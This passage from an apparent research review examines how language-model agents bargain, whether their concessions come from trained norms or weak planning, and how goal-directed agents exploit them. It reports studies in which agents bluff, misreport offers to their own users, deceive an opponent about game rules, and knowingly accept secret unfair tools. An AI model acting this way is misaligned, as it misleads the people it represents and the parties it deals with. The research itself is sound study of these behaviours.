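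In an Anthropic experiment with 69 participants, telling agents to bargain hard made no clear difference. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, and buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. The experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

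The agents followed instructions about style. One haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck because its principal had asked it to. Another said its reply was late because it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human who trades online, as Leibo and colleagues would expect of an actor that completes patterns.

### Two explanations for giving ground

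Language models also conceded more readily than people in a game designed to be unfamiliar to them. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player began with ten of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. The other colours were worth between 10 cents and $1 a chip, and each player knew only their own values. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another.

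The team recruited 216 people, who kept their gains as a bonus, and then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024. The team also wrote a program that estimated the other players' values from their past responses and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for itself. The program captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, GPT-4o captured 62% and people 59%.

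People and GPT-4o reached these similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often rejected their offers. The models tended to offer more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and many of their offers would have left them worse off. Other copies of the same model accepted most of these offers, so the models sometimes lacked the chips for a better trade later. No model played against a person, so the experiment does not show how much a person would have taken from such a generous partner.

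One explanation for this behaviour is that the models follow norms they acquired in training. Developers reward helpful, agreeable answers, and a model may keep giving them when it is supposed to be bargaining. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) take this view in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, arguing that the dispositions that make an assistant pleasant can make it a poor representative, because it discloses too much and gives in at the first resistance.

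The other explanation is weak planning. A model may try to get a good price but fail to work out which series of offers would achieve it. Qian and colleagues mention both kinds of cause and say that their experiment cannot separate them. Fairness alone cannot explain giving five chips for one, because a norm of equal exchange doesn't require it. But if the models were merely bad at arithmetic, one would expect greedy mistakes about as often as generous ones.

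The explanations make different predictions about some changes.

| Change | If trained norms are the cause | If weak planning is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Concedes as much as before, unless its training also changes | Concedes less and finds better trades |
| Different role | Is tougher where the role calls for it | Makes similar mistakes in every role |
| Higher stakes | Concedes the same share, unless the norm depends on the sum | Concedes the same share, unless it plans more carefully |

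### Knowledge that does not help its owner

A good planner should get a better deal when it knows what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* with agents negotiating the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each agent had its own random weights for how much each term mattered. In some conditions, an agent also saw a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The team ran the main experiments on Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition, and repeated them on DeepSeek-R1.

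The table gives average scores, where 0 is the point at which an agent would walk away and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. Cosentino and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But when agents made a concession, they seldom gained on their own priorities in the same offer. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model of car or its interior got almost the same price as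 those that didn't.

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents lack multi-turn strategy. To test whether structure would help, they required agents to name something to concede and something to demand before each offer. Informed agents then failed to agree in 20% of negotiations, up from 13%, and their deals were no more efficient. This is consistent with weak planning, since the agents could state a trade without building a series of offers around it. However, the seller also used its information much as a helpful shop assistant would after learning a customer's tastes. An agent with that habit could name a concession and a demand and still be just as accommodating.

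The final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on how much either agent cared about price. A custom of meeting halfway would have this effect, as it did for the decent seller, whose price fell when the buyer made a lower first offer. An agent that plans poorly and relies too much on numbers in the conversation would produce the same pattern, so the effect of opening prices is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

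Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that agents can do better by knowing less, a result that opening offers help to explain. Their agents bargained over groceries such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each side had a price limit, and in some conditions one side knew both limits while the other knew only a range for its opponent's. Each of five models played 80 games against itself in every condition.

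| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only seller informed | Seller's share, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

The uninformed side took most of the surplus in every model and both roles, whereas in standard theory the informed side does. Suppose the seller of a bag of rice will accept no less than $1.80, the buyer will pay no more than $2.40, and the seller opens at $2.40. A buyer who knows the seller's limit might open at $1.80, and they would meet halfway at $2.10. A buyer who knows only that the limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10 might open at $1.30, and they would meet at $1.85. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of games, while fully informed agents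 did in 5% to 7%. Informed agents also conceded more when facing uninformed ones than when both sides knew everything.

The informed agents' claims about their own limits were misleading on average, so honesty does not explain why they held back. GPT-5.2 rated the truthfulness of these claims from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (open even against the agent's own interest). The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one. Uninformed agents were somewhat trusting, averaging 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity. A second model gave different absolute scores but ranked the conditions in nearly the same order.

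Norms of haggling might predict this mixture of bluffing and conceding, which a general norm of being helpful and honest does not. In written accounts of markets, sellers often insist that they can't go lower and then do, so an agent that completes such a text would bluff and concede too. Weak planning also fits this behavior, because a bluff is of little use to an agent that has no plan for what to do next. When the team let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices, uninformed buyers lost about half their advantage, but uninformed sellers kept most of theirs. Much of the effect therefore came from the offers themselves.

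### Stronger models

The comparison of Opus and Haiku in Project Deal supports the weak-planning explanation, since both models came from the same company and the stronger one got better prices as both buyer and seller. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers more models and separates the size of the gains from how they are divided, which the Project Deal prices combine. In 9,840 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba agreed on a quantity and a payment for a supply contract.

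Stronger models created more value and made fewer blunders. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party. The rate fell to 0.6% in the middle group and zero in the strongest. Few norms would require a firm's agent to accept a loss, so these contracts are good evidence of limited skill.

How the two sides split the gains depended less on how strong the models were. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Both sides were equally skilled and every model played the same game, so a skill gap between buyer and seller can't explain why the split varied so much between companies, but differences in training could. The strongest Qwen model also kept only 27% of the gains as a seller against the other companies' best models.

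Even these differences between companies were small compared with the effect of the prompt. The prompt included figures for how quickly each side's money lost value with delay, and these accounted for 90% of the variation that the study's design produced in the split. Agents evidently act on instructions about how patient to be, unlike the Project Deal agents that were told to be aggressive. Agents may find it easier to use a number in a calculation than to follow a general instruction about bargaining style.

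Newer models can also haggle much harder over a price. Hua and colleagues scored several models from 0 to 1 on six tasks. In the two price tasks, the score is the share of the bargaining range an agent wins. The first two score columns are for a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, before and after the team trained a separate copy for each task.

| Task | Small model | Small model, trained | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
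|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an advertised item | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Purchase in a marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Meeting time | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| Terms of a job | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |

GPT-5.5 took nearly all of the surplus in the marketplace, so accommodating behaviour is not a permanent feature of language models. It was hardly better than GPT-5.2 at dividing items or agreeing on a job, where an agent does well by learning what the other side values and making trades. If earlier models were accommodating because they planned poorly, we would expect stronger models to improve in the marketplace, although OpenAI may also have changed how it trains them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues could not have detected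 this toughness by pairing copies of GPT-5.5, because two equally tough copies can still split the surplus evenly.

Models do not necessarily come closer to human norms of fairness as they improve. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models judged whether divisions of resources were acceptable. Advanced reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, agreed with people's judgements less often than some smaller models did. If norms explain how the strongest models share a surplus, people may not fully recognise those norms.

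### Changing the training but not the size

Hua and colleagues' small model is a useful test because training changed how it bargained without making it larger. The team rewarded it only for the final outcome of each negotiation. As a buyer, it opened below its target price in 3% of cases before training and 78% afterwards. In the marketplace, it finished ahead of GPT-5.2, a much larger model. Hard bargaining over a single price evidently does not take much general ability, so GPT-5.2 probably got worse deals than it could have for some reason other than a lack of ability.

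The training may still have taught the model a skill as well as removing a habit. For the two price tasks, the team first had to train the model on examples of bargaining so that it would try hard tactics often enough for the reward to strengthen them. A model that almost never makes a low opening offer could be following a norm against it or could be unaware that it works.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models to find out what models learn before developers turn them into assistants. Each pair consisted of a *base model*, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to give answers that people approve of. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated cooperation.

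The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Its advantage appeared only once players had a history to respond to. In the first round of the bargaining game, the assistant version did better in 61 comparisons and the base model in 32, but from the second round on, the base model did better in 82 and the assistant version in 4. Assistant versions also did better on games that people play just once. Shapira and colleagues conclude that further training leaves a model's knowledge intact but makes it less likely to express behavior that people engage in but don't approve of, such as bluffing and retaliation.

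This supports the explanation based on norms, since a model that can predict retaliation but seldom expresses it does not lack knowledge. But predicting what a person will do is different from bargaining well. The assistant versions' predictions for one-shot games were also closer to Nash equilibrium, so training did not simply make them predict more kindness. It may have taught them several kinds of approved conduct, including textbook rationality, which Leibo and colleagues regard as another norm.

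### Changing the role

In the car negotiations, sellers moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers using the same model moved theirs away from what they believed the seller wanted. A general weakness in planning would affect both roles, so the difference looks more like the effect of a norm that sellers should please customers.

If so, the norm is not common to all models. OpenAI's sellers took 60% of the gains in the supply-chain game, where Qwen sellers were the most generous. The car study also relied mainly on a Qwen model. But in the grocery game, Qwen3.5-9B sellers took 60% of the surplus when neither side knew the other's limit. The norm for sellers may therefore depend on the kind of sale as well as on the model.

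An agent's situation also changes when its principal joins the conversation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents whose prompts described a user's preferences with agents that had to ask a simulated user about them. The user could give advice during the negotiation and had to approve the final deal. The study covered eight models and seven games, including a bicycle sale, in 11,200 runs. Both sides' agents ran on the same model, and GPT-5.6 Terra played the user.

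| User | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the other side | Misconduct towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | 2.6% | – |
| Present but passive | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Gives advice only at the start | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Gives advice throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

Agents with an active user generally conceded in smaller steps and made more offers. They also presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of runs, compared with 3% when no user was present. For example, one user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Use of this tactic was only weakly related to how well the agents performed.

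The extra payout came from what the user said, since a passive user who only deferred to the agent brought no gain. The payout also rose by 9.6% when the agent was GPT-5.6 Terra, the same model that played the user, so that gain can't be explained by a skilled user lending its strategy to a weaker agent. The agent behaved differently when it answered to someone who wanted a good price, as one would expect if it was following a role. The exchange also gave it more chances to reason about the deal, so planning may have contributed.

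Payouts rose by 12.4% in the bicycle sale and by more than 25% in two simpler games, all of which were about a single sum. They did not change significantly when agents divided several kinds of item that each side valued differently. Together with GPT-5.5's scores, this suggests that the two explanations apply to different parts of bargaining. How hard an agent pushes on a price seems to depend largely on its training and role, while skill seems to matter more for finding trades that benefit both sides.

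The effect also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 19.0% more with an active user, while the average change for Claude Sonnet 5 was 1.7%, too small to distinguish from zero.

The misconduct in the table consists of inaccurate statements, invented urgency and offers outside the scope of the deal. An agent might tell its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Such statements did not raise payouts, and many look like errors in keeping track of two conversations. A norm of loyalty to the user would not explain them, because they were often made to the user. Longer negotiations accounted for only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the other side.

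An agent in a neutral role can be accommodating without betraying a side. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated in pairs over a geography teacher's sale of a web domain to a small-business owner. For some pairs, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in confidence after they had agreed, then proposed a revised contract, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

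Both people accepted GPT-4.1's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. GPT-4.1 kept the price the same in 73 of its 75 proposals and added terms such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the original agreements had included terms besides price. People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who did not. Some of the difference may come from the attention people received in interviews, which the comparison group did not have.

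Weak planning matters less here, because the intermediary hears both sides' interests and makes a single proposal instead of a series of offers. Many of its additions also required little of either party, so they were easier to find than an exchange of real concessions. An intermediary whose clients have already settled the price should leave it alone, but that is also the safest way to get both of them to accept the proposal. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be useful in this role, but not whether the model was following a norm or calculating what people would agree to.

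### Raising the stakes

There is little evidence on how language-model agents negotiate when the stakes are high. The median item in Project Deal cost $12, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the five off-the-shelf models only on goods worth a few dollars. They tested more expensive goods only with small models they had trained on groceries to maximise profit. Those models had learned to bargain harder and less honestly, and they continued to do so at every price level, but this doesn't show how an ordinary assistant would treat a large sum.

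Multiplying all the prices by a thousand would not be a good test. An agent that gives up a quarter of the surplus on a $60 bicycle would give up the same share on a $60,000 machine if it made the same offers multiplied by a thousand. A norm of meeting halfway applies equally to both sales, and both are equally hard to plan. The agent's behavior should change only if it treats large sums as a different kind of situation or reasons for longer because more is at stake.

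An experimenter could separate these possibilities by changing only the sum at stake and keeping the agent's reasoning time fixed. If the agent bargains harder over larger sums, it probably has a norm that distinguishes a favour to a neighbour from a serious purchase. To test planning instead, the experimenter could keep the sum fixed and give the agent more time to reason. An agent that concedes because it plans badly should then improve, while one that considers it proper to meet halfway may use the extra time to calculate the midpoint more precisely.

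## Exploitation by goal-directed agents

An agent that considers it proper to meet halfway gives the other side a reason to start from an extreme offer. In the bicycle sale, the buyer's agent opens at 20 instead of 50, so it pays 45 instead of 60. The seller's agent receives 15 less, but it is unclear in what sense it has lost anything, because it was not trying to get 60 and it behaved as it thinks a seller should.

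### What counts as a loss

A maximiser loses when it gets less utility than it could have had. For an agent without a utility function, loss can be measured in at least three other ways. The first compares the result with its *principal's interests*, meaning what the owner would have wanted from the sale. The second compares its *material payoff*, the money it got, with what it could have got by bargaining differently. The third compares the result with what the agent would have got if the other side had followed the same *norm*. A buyer who followed the decent seller's norm would have opened with a price it considered reasonable, say 50, and paid 60.

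These yardsticks can disagree about the same sale.

| Sale | Principal's interests | Material payoff | Norm among compliant parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer opens at 20 and pays 45. The owner only wants the bicycle gone by Saturday. | no loss | loss of 15 | loss of 15 |
| The seller's agent mentions a hidden crack, and the price falls from 60 to 50. The buyer is a colleague the owner would not want to deceive. | no loss | loss of 10 | no loss |
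| Both agents follow a custom of charging 60. A dealer would have paid 75, and the owner needs the money. | loss of 15 | loss of 15 | no loss |

In the sale of the cracked bicycle, the buyer gains 10 from the seller's predictable honesty. If we judged exploitation only by material payoff, every honest disclosure that lowers a price would count. Most experiments still use material payoff because it is easy to measure. A firm that deploys an agent should care more about its own interests as principal, which include both money and reputation. The comparison with compliant parties is closest to what people usually mean when they complain that someone took advantage of them.

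### The argument that norm-followers lose

The case against norm-following agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A norm-following agent's conduct is predictable from its norms.
2. A goal-directed agent can find its best response to that conduct.
3. The best response leaves the norm-following agent worse off.
4. Therefore, a norm-following agent loses when it meets a capable goal-directed one.

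The argument applies well to the decent seller. A buyer's agent that knows the seller asks for 70, meets offers halfway and won't go below 40 should offer 10. The halfway price is then 40, and the buyer takes the whole surplus. An offer of 20 would make the halfway price 45, which is 5 more than the buyer needs to pay.

Norms make conduct predictable, which is part of their use, and predictability is a weakness only if the predicted conduct is easy to exploit. Maximisers are predictable too. In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money will accept an offer of 1 out of 100. A responder with a norm of refusing anything below a third is just as predictable, but a proposer who knows the norm will offer at least a third.

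Predictability can also deter threats. Suppose a buyer threatens to post a false review, which would cost the seller 12 in later sales, unless the price drops by 10. The time and trouble of writing the review are worth 1 to the buyer. A seller's agent that weighs only the consequences of this sale gives up 10 to save 12, so the threat works. If the agent's norm is never to give in to threats, and the buyer knows this, the buyer gains nothing by threatening. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a bargainer can become stronger by binding itself in a way the other side can see. A goal-directed agent can announce the same policy, but it has a reason to abandon the policy once it is threatened. The norm deters the threat only if the buyer knows about it in advance. If the buyer learns of it after making the threat, and posts the review out of spite, refusing costs the seller 12.

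Some norm-following agents are hard to predict. Leibo and colleagues' pattern-completing actor chooses partly at random, and its choice also depends on how it classifies the situation. A buyer may not know whether the seller's agent will treat the deal as a favour to a student or as the sale of a collector's piece.

### Norms that respond to a breach

The argument also depends on the norm-follower cooperating whatever the other side does. Under many norms, people stop cooperating with those who don't reciprocate. A shopkeeper stops giving credit to customers who don't pay, and neighbours stop lending tools to someone who never returns them. A goal-directed agent may therefore do best by cooperating with someone who follows such a norm.

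The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma makes this precise. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose one agent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. After each round, another follows with probability *δ*. Three plans for its opponent are worth comparing.

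| Opponent's plan | Expected total | Total if *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − *δ*) | 30 |
| Always defect | 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) | 14 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5/(1 − *δ*²) | 26.3 |

Cooperating is the best of these plans if *δ* is at least two-thirds, even for an opponent that doesn't share the norm or care about the other agent. If the opponent knows which round is the last, it can gain by defecting then, but over ten rounds this raises its total only from 30 to 32 and lowers the tit-for-tat player's from 30 to 27.

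Piche and colleagues found the same effect in language-model agents. They trained one agent to reciprocate, using a method called Advantage Alignment, and then kept it fixed. A second agent, which learned to earn as much as possible against the first, ended up cooperating.

This defence requires an agent to notice the breach. In the bicycle sale, the seller's agent never finds out how much the buyer would have paid, so it can't tell whether a buyer who offers 20 is sly or ignorant. The offer also complies with a norm that says only to meet offers halfway. The norm needs a clause about which offers the agent should answer. If the seller's agent ignores offers below half its asking price, the buyer's best offer is 35, and the price is 52.50. The buyer still benefits from knowing the norm, but much less than when it could offer 10.

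Agents can also punish partners that aren't cheating, as Stastny and colleagues' agents did when they treated a different principle of fairness as cheating. An agent that avoids this mistake by switching norms has to give way to partners that won't switch.

There is some evidence that walking away restrains a greedy opponent even when it isn't meant as punishment. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer's agent to get low prices from a seller running on the same base model. The agent's reward was the share it won of the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget, or zero if there was no deal.

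A norm of walking away does little to protect an agent that the other side can talk out of leaving. Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to make very low offers, and sellers began to walk away. The share of possible deals it completed fell to its lowest point, and its reward stopped rising. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and sellers came back. Later in training its offers fell again, but it still closed about 90% of possible deals because it had become better at keeping sellers in the conversation. In one negotiation it had a budget of $56, opened at $10, and later told the seller that it could go no higher than $30, which the seller accepted.

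### A money pump for the polite guest

An agent can also lose money without anyone breaking a norm. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The professor pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 poorer.

Sen's polite guest can get into similar trouble because the slice she takes depends on what else is on the plate, which a host can change. Suppose she starts with the small slice and would pay 10 cents for a bigger one if it is polite to have it, and 10 cents to avoid looking greedy.

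| Step | What the host does | What the guest does | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers the medium slice while a large one is on the plate | pays to swap small for medium | 10 cents |
| 2 | removes the large slice, so that hers is the largest | pays to swap medium for small | 20 cents |
| 3 | brings the large slice back and repeats the first offer | pays to swap small for medium | 30 cents |

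After two steps, the guest has the slice she started with and 20 cents less. The host can repeat these steps until the guest runs out of money.

The pump works only if the guest's norm is rather odd. Several ordinary norms would stop it. Most people's manners, for example, are against *taking* the largest slice, and a guest who already has the medium slice takes nothing by keeping it, even if the host then removes the larger one.

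| Norm | Where the pump stops | What the guest has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Do not pay your host for food. | step 1 | nothing |
| Do not take the largest slice, but you may keep what you have. | step 2 | 10 cents, for a slice she prefers |
| Judge a choice by what was on the plate when you made it. | step 2 | 10 cents, for a slice she prefers |
| Stop trading with someone who keeps changing the offer to your cost. | step 3 | 20 cents |

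An agent must remember earlier trades to follow the norm against trading with such a host. A software agent that starts each trade with no record of the previous one could lose 20 cents on every round trip.

Foresight also protects the guest. If she knows what the host is planning, she can reason backwards. She would pay to swap back at step 2, so paying at step 1 would leave her with the small slice and 20 cents less. She does better to refuse at the start. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, but adds that a pump shows irrationality only if its victim knew the whole set-up in advance, since anyone can lose to someone who knows more.

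He therefore designs a money pump that works on people who look ahead. The professor, who holds A, can pay a small sum now to keep A and end the matter. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B, and if he refuses that too, C. The professor knows that he would take C over A at the last step, so at the step before he would take B to avoid ending up with C. Refusing to pay now would therefore leave him with B. He prefers A to B even after the payment, so he pays to keep a contract he already has.

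This version of the money pump requires cyclic preferences, which the guest does not have. She most prefers a medium slice when a larger one is available, then a small slice, then a medium slice when it is the largest. Because this is an ordinary ranking, no series of offers can exploit her if she fully foresees it. The original pump works on her only if she treats each offer as the last.

A medium slice can arguably count as a different outcome depending on which slices are next to it. Gustafsson allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and wanting not to look greedy seems reasonable enough to pass that test.

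Gustafsson would be less likely to accept a norm that judges a choice by which options were available earlier. His arguments assume that what an agent should do depends only on the options it still has. He also argues that having adopted a plan is no reason to stick to it, and that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the time. Many norms conflict with these claims, because someone who keeps a promise or respects the order of a queue is acting on what happened earlier. Gustafsson's criticism is serious for agents that are supposed to choose by preference. It has less force against an agent that keeps a promise because it promised, since that agent does not choose by its present preferences.

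### Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues tested whether a learner could discover another model's weaknesses by trial and error. In their game, *Trust-and-Split*, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other player. Neither knows who has the winning hand until they compare hands.

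Each player sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to their claims. Both then see the hands and the claims, so each can tell whether the other lied before the next round.

The two players earn the most points together if they tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. Each then gets 100 points in half of the rounds and nothing in the others. A player who always claims all ten coins can do slightly better against a partner who shares. That player still gets 100 points with the winning hand, but also gets 5 points with the losing hand, because both players claim ten and each receives five coins, which are worth 1 point each to the player with the losing hand.

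Piche and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the two players' combined points and others to maximise only their own. The table compares the agents' average points per round with what perfect play of each kind would give.

| Pair | Perfect play | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two sharers | 50 each | 49.9 each |
| Sharer against claimer | 25 against 52.5 | 17.5 against 50.6 |
| Two claimers | 27.5 each | 27.5 each |

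The sharer earned 32.4 points less than sharers earn with each other, and 10 points less than it would have earned by claiming everything too. The claimer earned only 0.7 points more than sharers earn with each other. Most of what the sharer lost did not go to the claimer, because many coins went to the player who valued them less.

These figures partly support the argument against norm-followers, because in any mixture of claimers and sharers who never retaliate, the claimers earn more. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 0.7 as sharers become more common. But a population of sharers earns nearly twice as much as a population of claimers. A principal choosing an agent for itself therefore has reason to choose a claimer, even though the principals as a group would do better with sharers.

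### Learning to exploit a fixed model

The sharers in that comparison had training designed to make them cooperate. Piche and colleagues also used an opponent with no training for the game, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. They kept its weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to maximise its own points against the larger one.

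The small model did badly at first. It pulled ahead after about 50 training steps, or about 3,200 games at 64 games per step, and the gap kept growing.

Some of the learner's success came from misstating the rules. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B has rock, the learner has scissors, and both have said so. The learner claims that scissors beat rock, so the coins are worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with such proposals. In one example from Piche and colleagues, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether the other player might be deceiving it.

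A learner trained against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, began to exploit it after about 150 steps, though this was a single run. The run took about 56 hours on one processor and cost about $300 in model usage fees.

These results are good evidence that a goal-directed agent can find a profitable response without anyone telling it how its opponent chooses. They also show that size alone doesn't protect a model. A buyer that meets a seller's agent only once can't practise on it for thousands of games, but if many sellers use the same model, the buyer can practise on its own copy first.

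The results are weaker evidence about norms. The mistaken belief that scissors beat rock doesn't follow from a norm of sharing, and a maximiser that made the same mistake would have lost the same points. Low reasoning effort probably made such mistakes more likely. GPT-OSS-120B also couldn't learn from one game to the next, while its opponent learned from all of them.

Liu and colleagues' experiment helps address the concern about low effort. After training their buyer against one seller, they tested it against GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, which it had not faced in training, and against a seller instructed to praise its own position and refuse nearly all offers. A score of 1 means the buyer won the whole bargaining range, and 0 means it gained nothing.

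| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.408 | 0.182 |
| Told to be unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 |

More reasoning helped the seller but did not prevent exploitation. GPT-5.4 still gave up more than twice as much to the trained buyer as to a copy of itself. The trained buyer's tough bargaining also lost it some deals. It closed 75% of the possible deals with GPT-5.4, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer.

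A blunt instruction not to yield protected the seller better than a stronger model did. This fits the view that whether an agent gets exploited depends more on its dispositions than on its reasoning ability. However, few principals would want an agent that refuses nearly everyone.

### Whether agents keep their norms when breach pays

An agent may stop following a norm that loses it points, for example when it is trained on payoffs. Piche and colleagues trained models from several families to maximise their own points while playing against themselves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models at first scored more than they would have if both had defected, but they eventually defected. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents still told each other the truth about their hands, but each then claimed all the coins. They may have stayed honest because it lost them few points once both sides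 were claiming everything.

Experience can also change an agent's behavior without changing its weights. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents opposed roles in bargaining over a single number. In one scenario, eight agents negotiate a city's nighttime noise limit. Some represent bars and clubs and want a higher limit, while the rest represent residents and want a lower one. In each of six rounds, every agent proposes a limit, and the agents score each other's proposals. The limit then moves by an average of the proposed changes, weighted by the scores. An agent breaks its role norm if it does not propose moving the limit in the direction its side wants.

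The feedback rewarded agents for such breaches when their side was outnumbered. Suppose the limit is 60 decibels, one bar owner proposes 70, seven residents propose 50, and all the scores are equal. The limit falls by 7.5. Each agent's feedback is the actual change divided by the change it proposed, kept between −1 and 1, so the bar owner gets −0.75. If the bar owner had proposed 55, the limit would have fallen by about 9.4, and the owner would have received the maximum feedback of 1.

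Breaches were most common when one side had seven agents and the other had one. They also became more common over the rounds for GPT-4.1-mini and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model's breaches rose mainly after the first round, and the GPT models' breaches rose from about the third. After extra training on examples of agents keeping to their roles, the Qwen model committed few breaches in any round.

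The other agents' prompts described a role but also told them that their overall objective was to maximise their reward. An agent that changed sides was following that instruction, so the change doesn't show that it abandoned its norms for selfish reasons. The trained agents had the same instruction and kept to their roles. This suggests that agents follow a norm more reliably when it is in their weights than when it is in their prompt, as Leibo and colleagues argue about implicit norms, although the test lasted only six rounds.

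Training gave less protection in a second game, where eight copies of a larger Qwen model chose whether to "collude". If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by a fifth. If too few did, the colluders lost a fifth of their capital and the others lost nothing. When four colluders were enough, training against colluding reduced the share of agents that colluded from 77% to 57% with one method and to 36% with another. When two or four were enough, early successes made collusion spread over the next rounds, even among trained agents. When six or eight were needed, early failures usually made collusion die out.

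Han and colleagues call this a loss of alignment. But in one of their prompts, "colluding" means investing in a shared pool from which everyone gains, so it is hard to see whom the agents wronged. Young's adaptive players would behave in much the same way, joining once enough others had joined. The game shows that agents can abandon a trained preference in response to evidence about what others do, but not that they will harm someone for gain.

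### Accepting an unfair advantage

The victims are easier to identify in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026). Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents in four-player games one of two secret tools, either a private channel for messages to one other player or a private hint about strategy. They told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

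Ten of the twelve models in the main study accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that the tool was unfair and then accepted it for the advantage.

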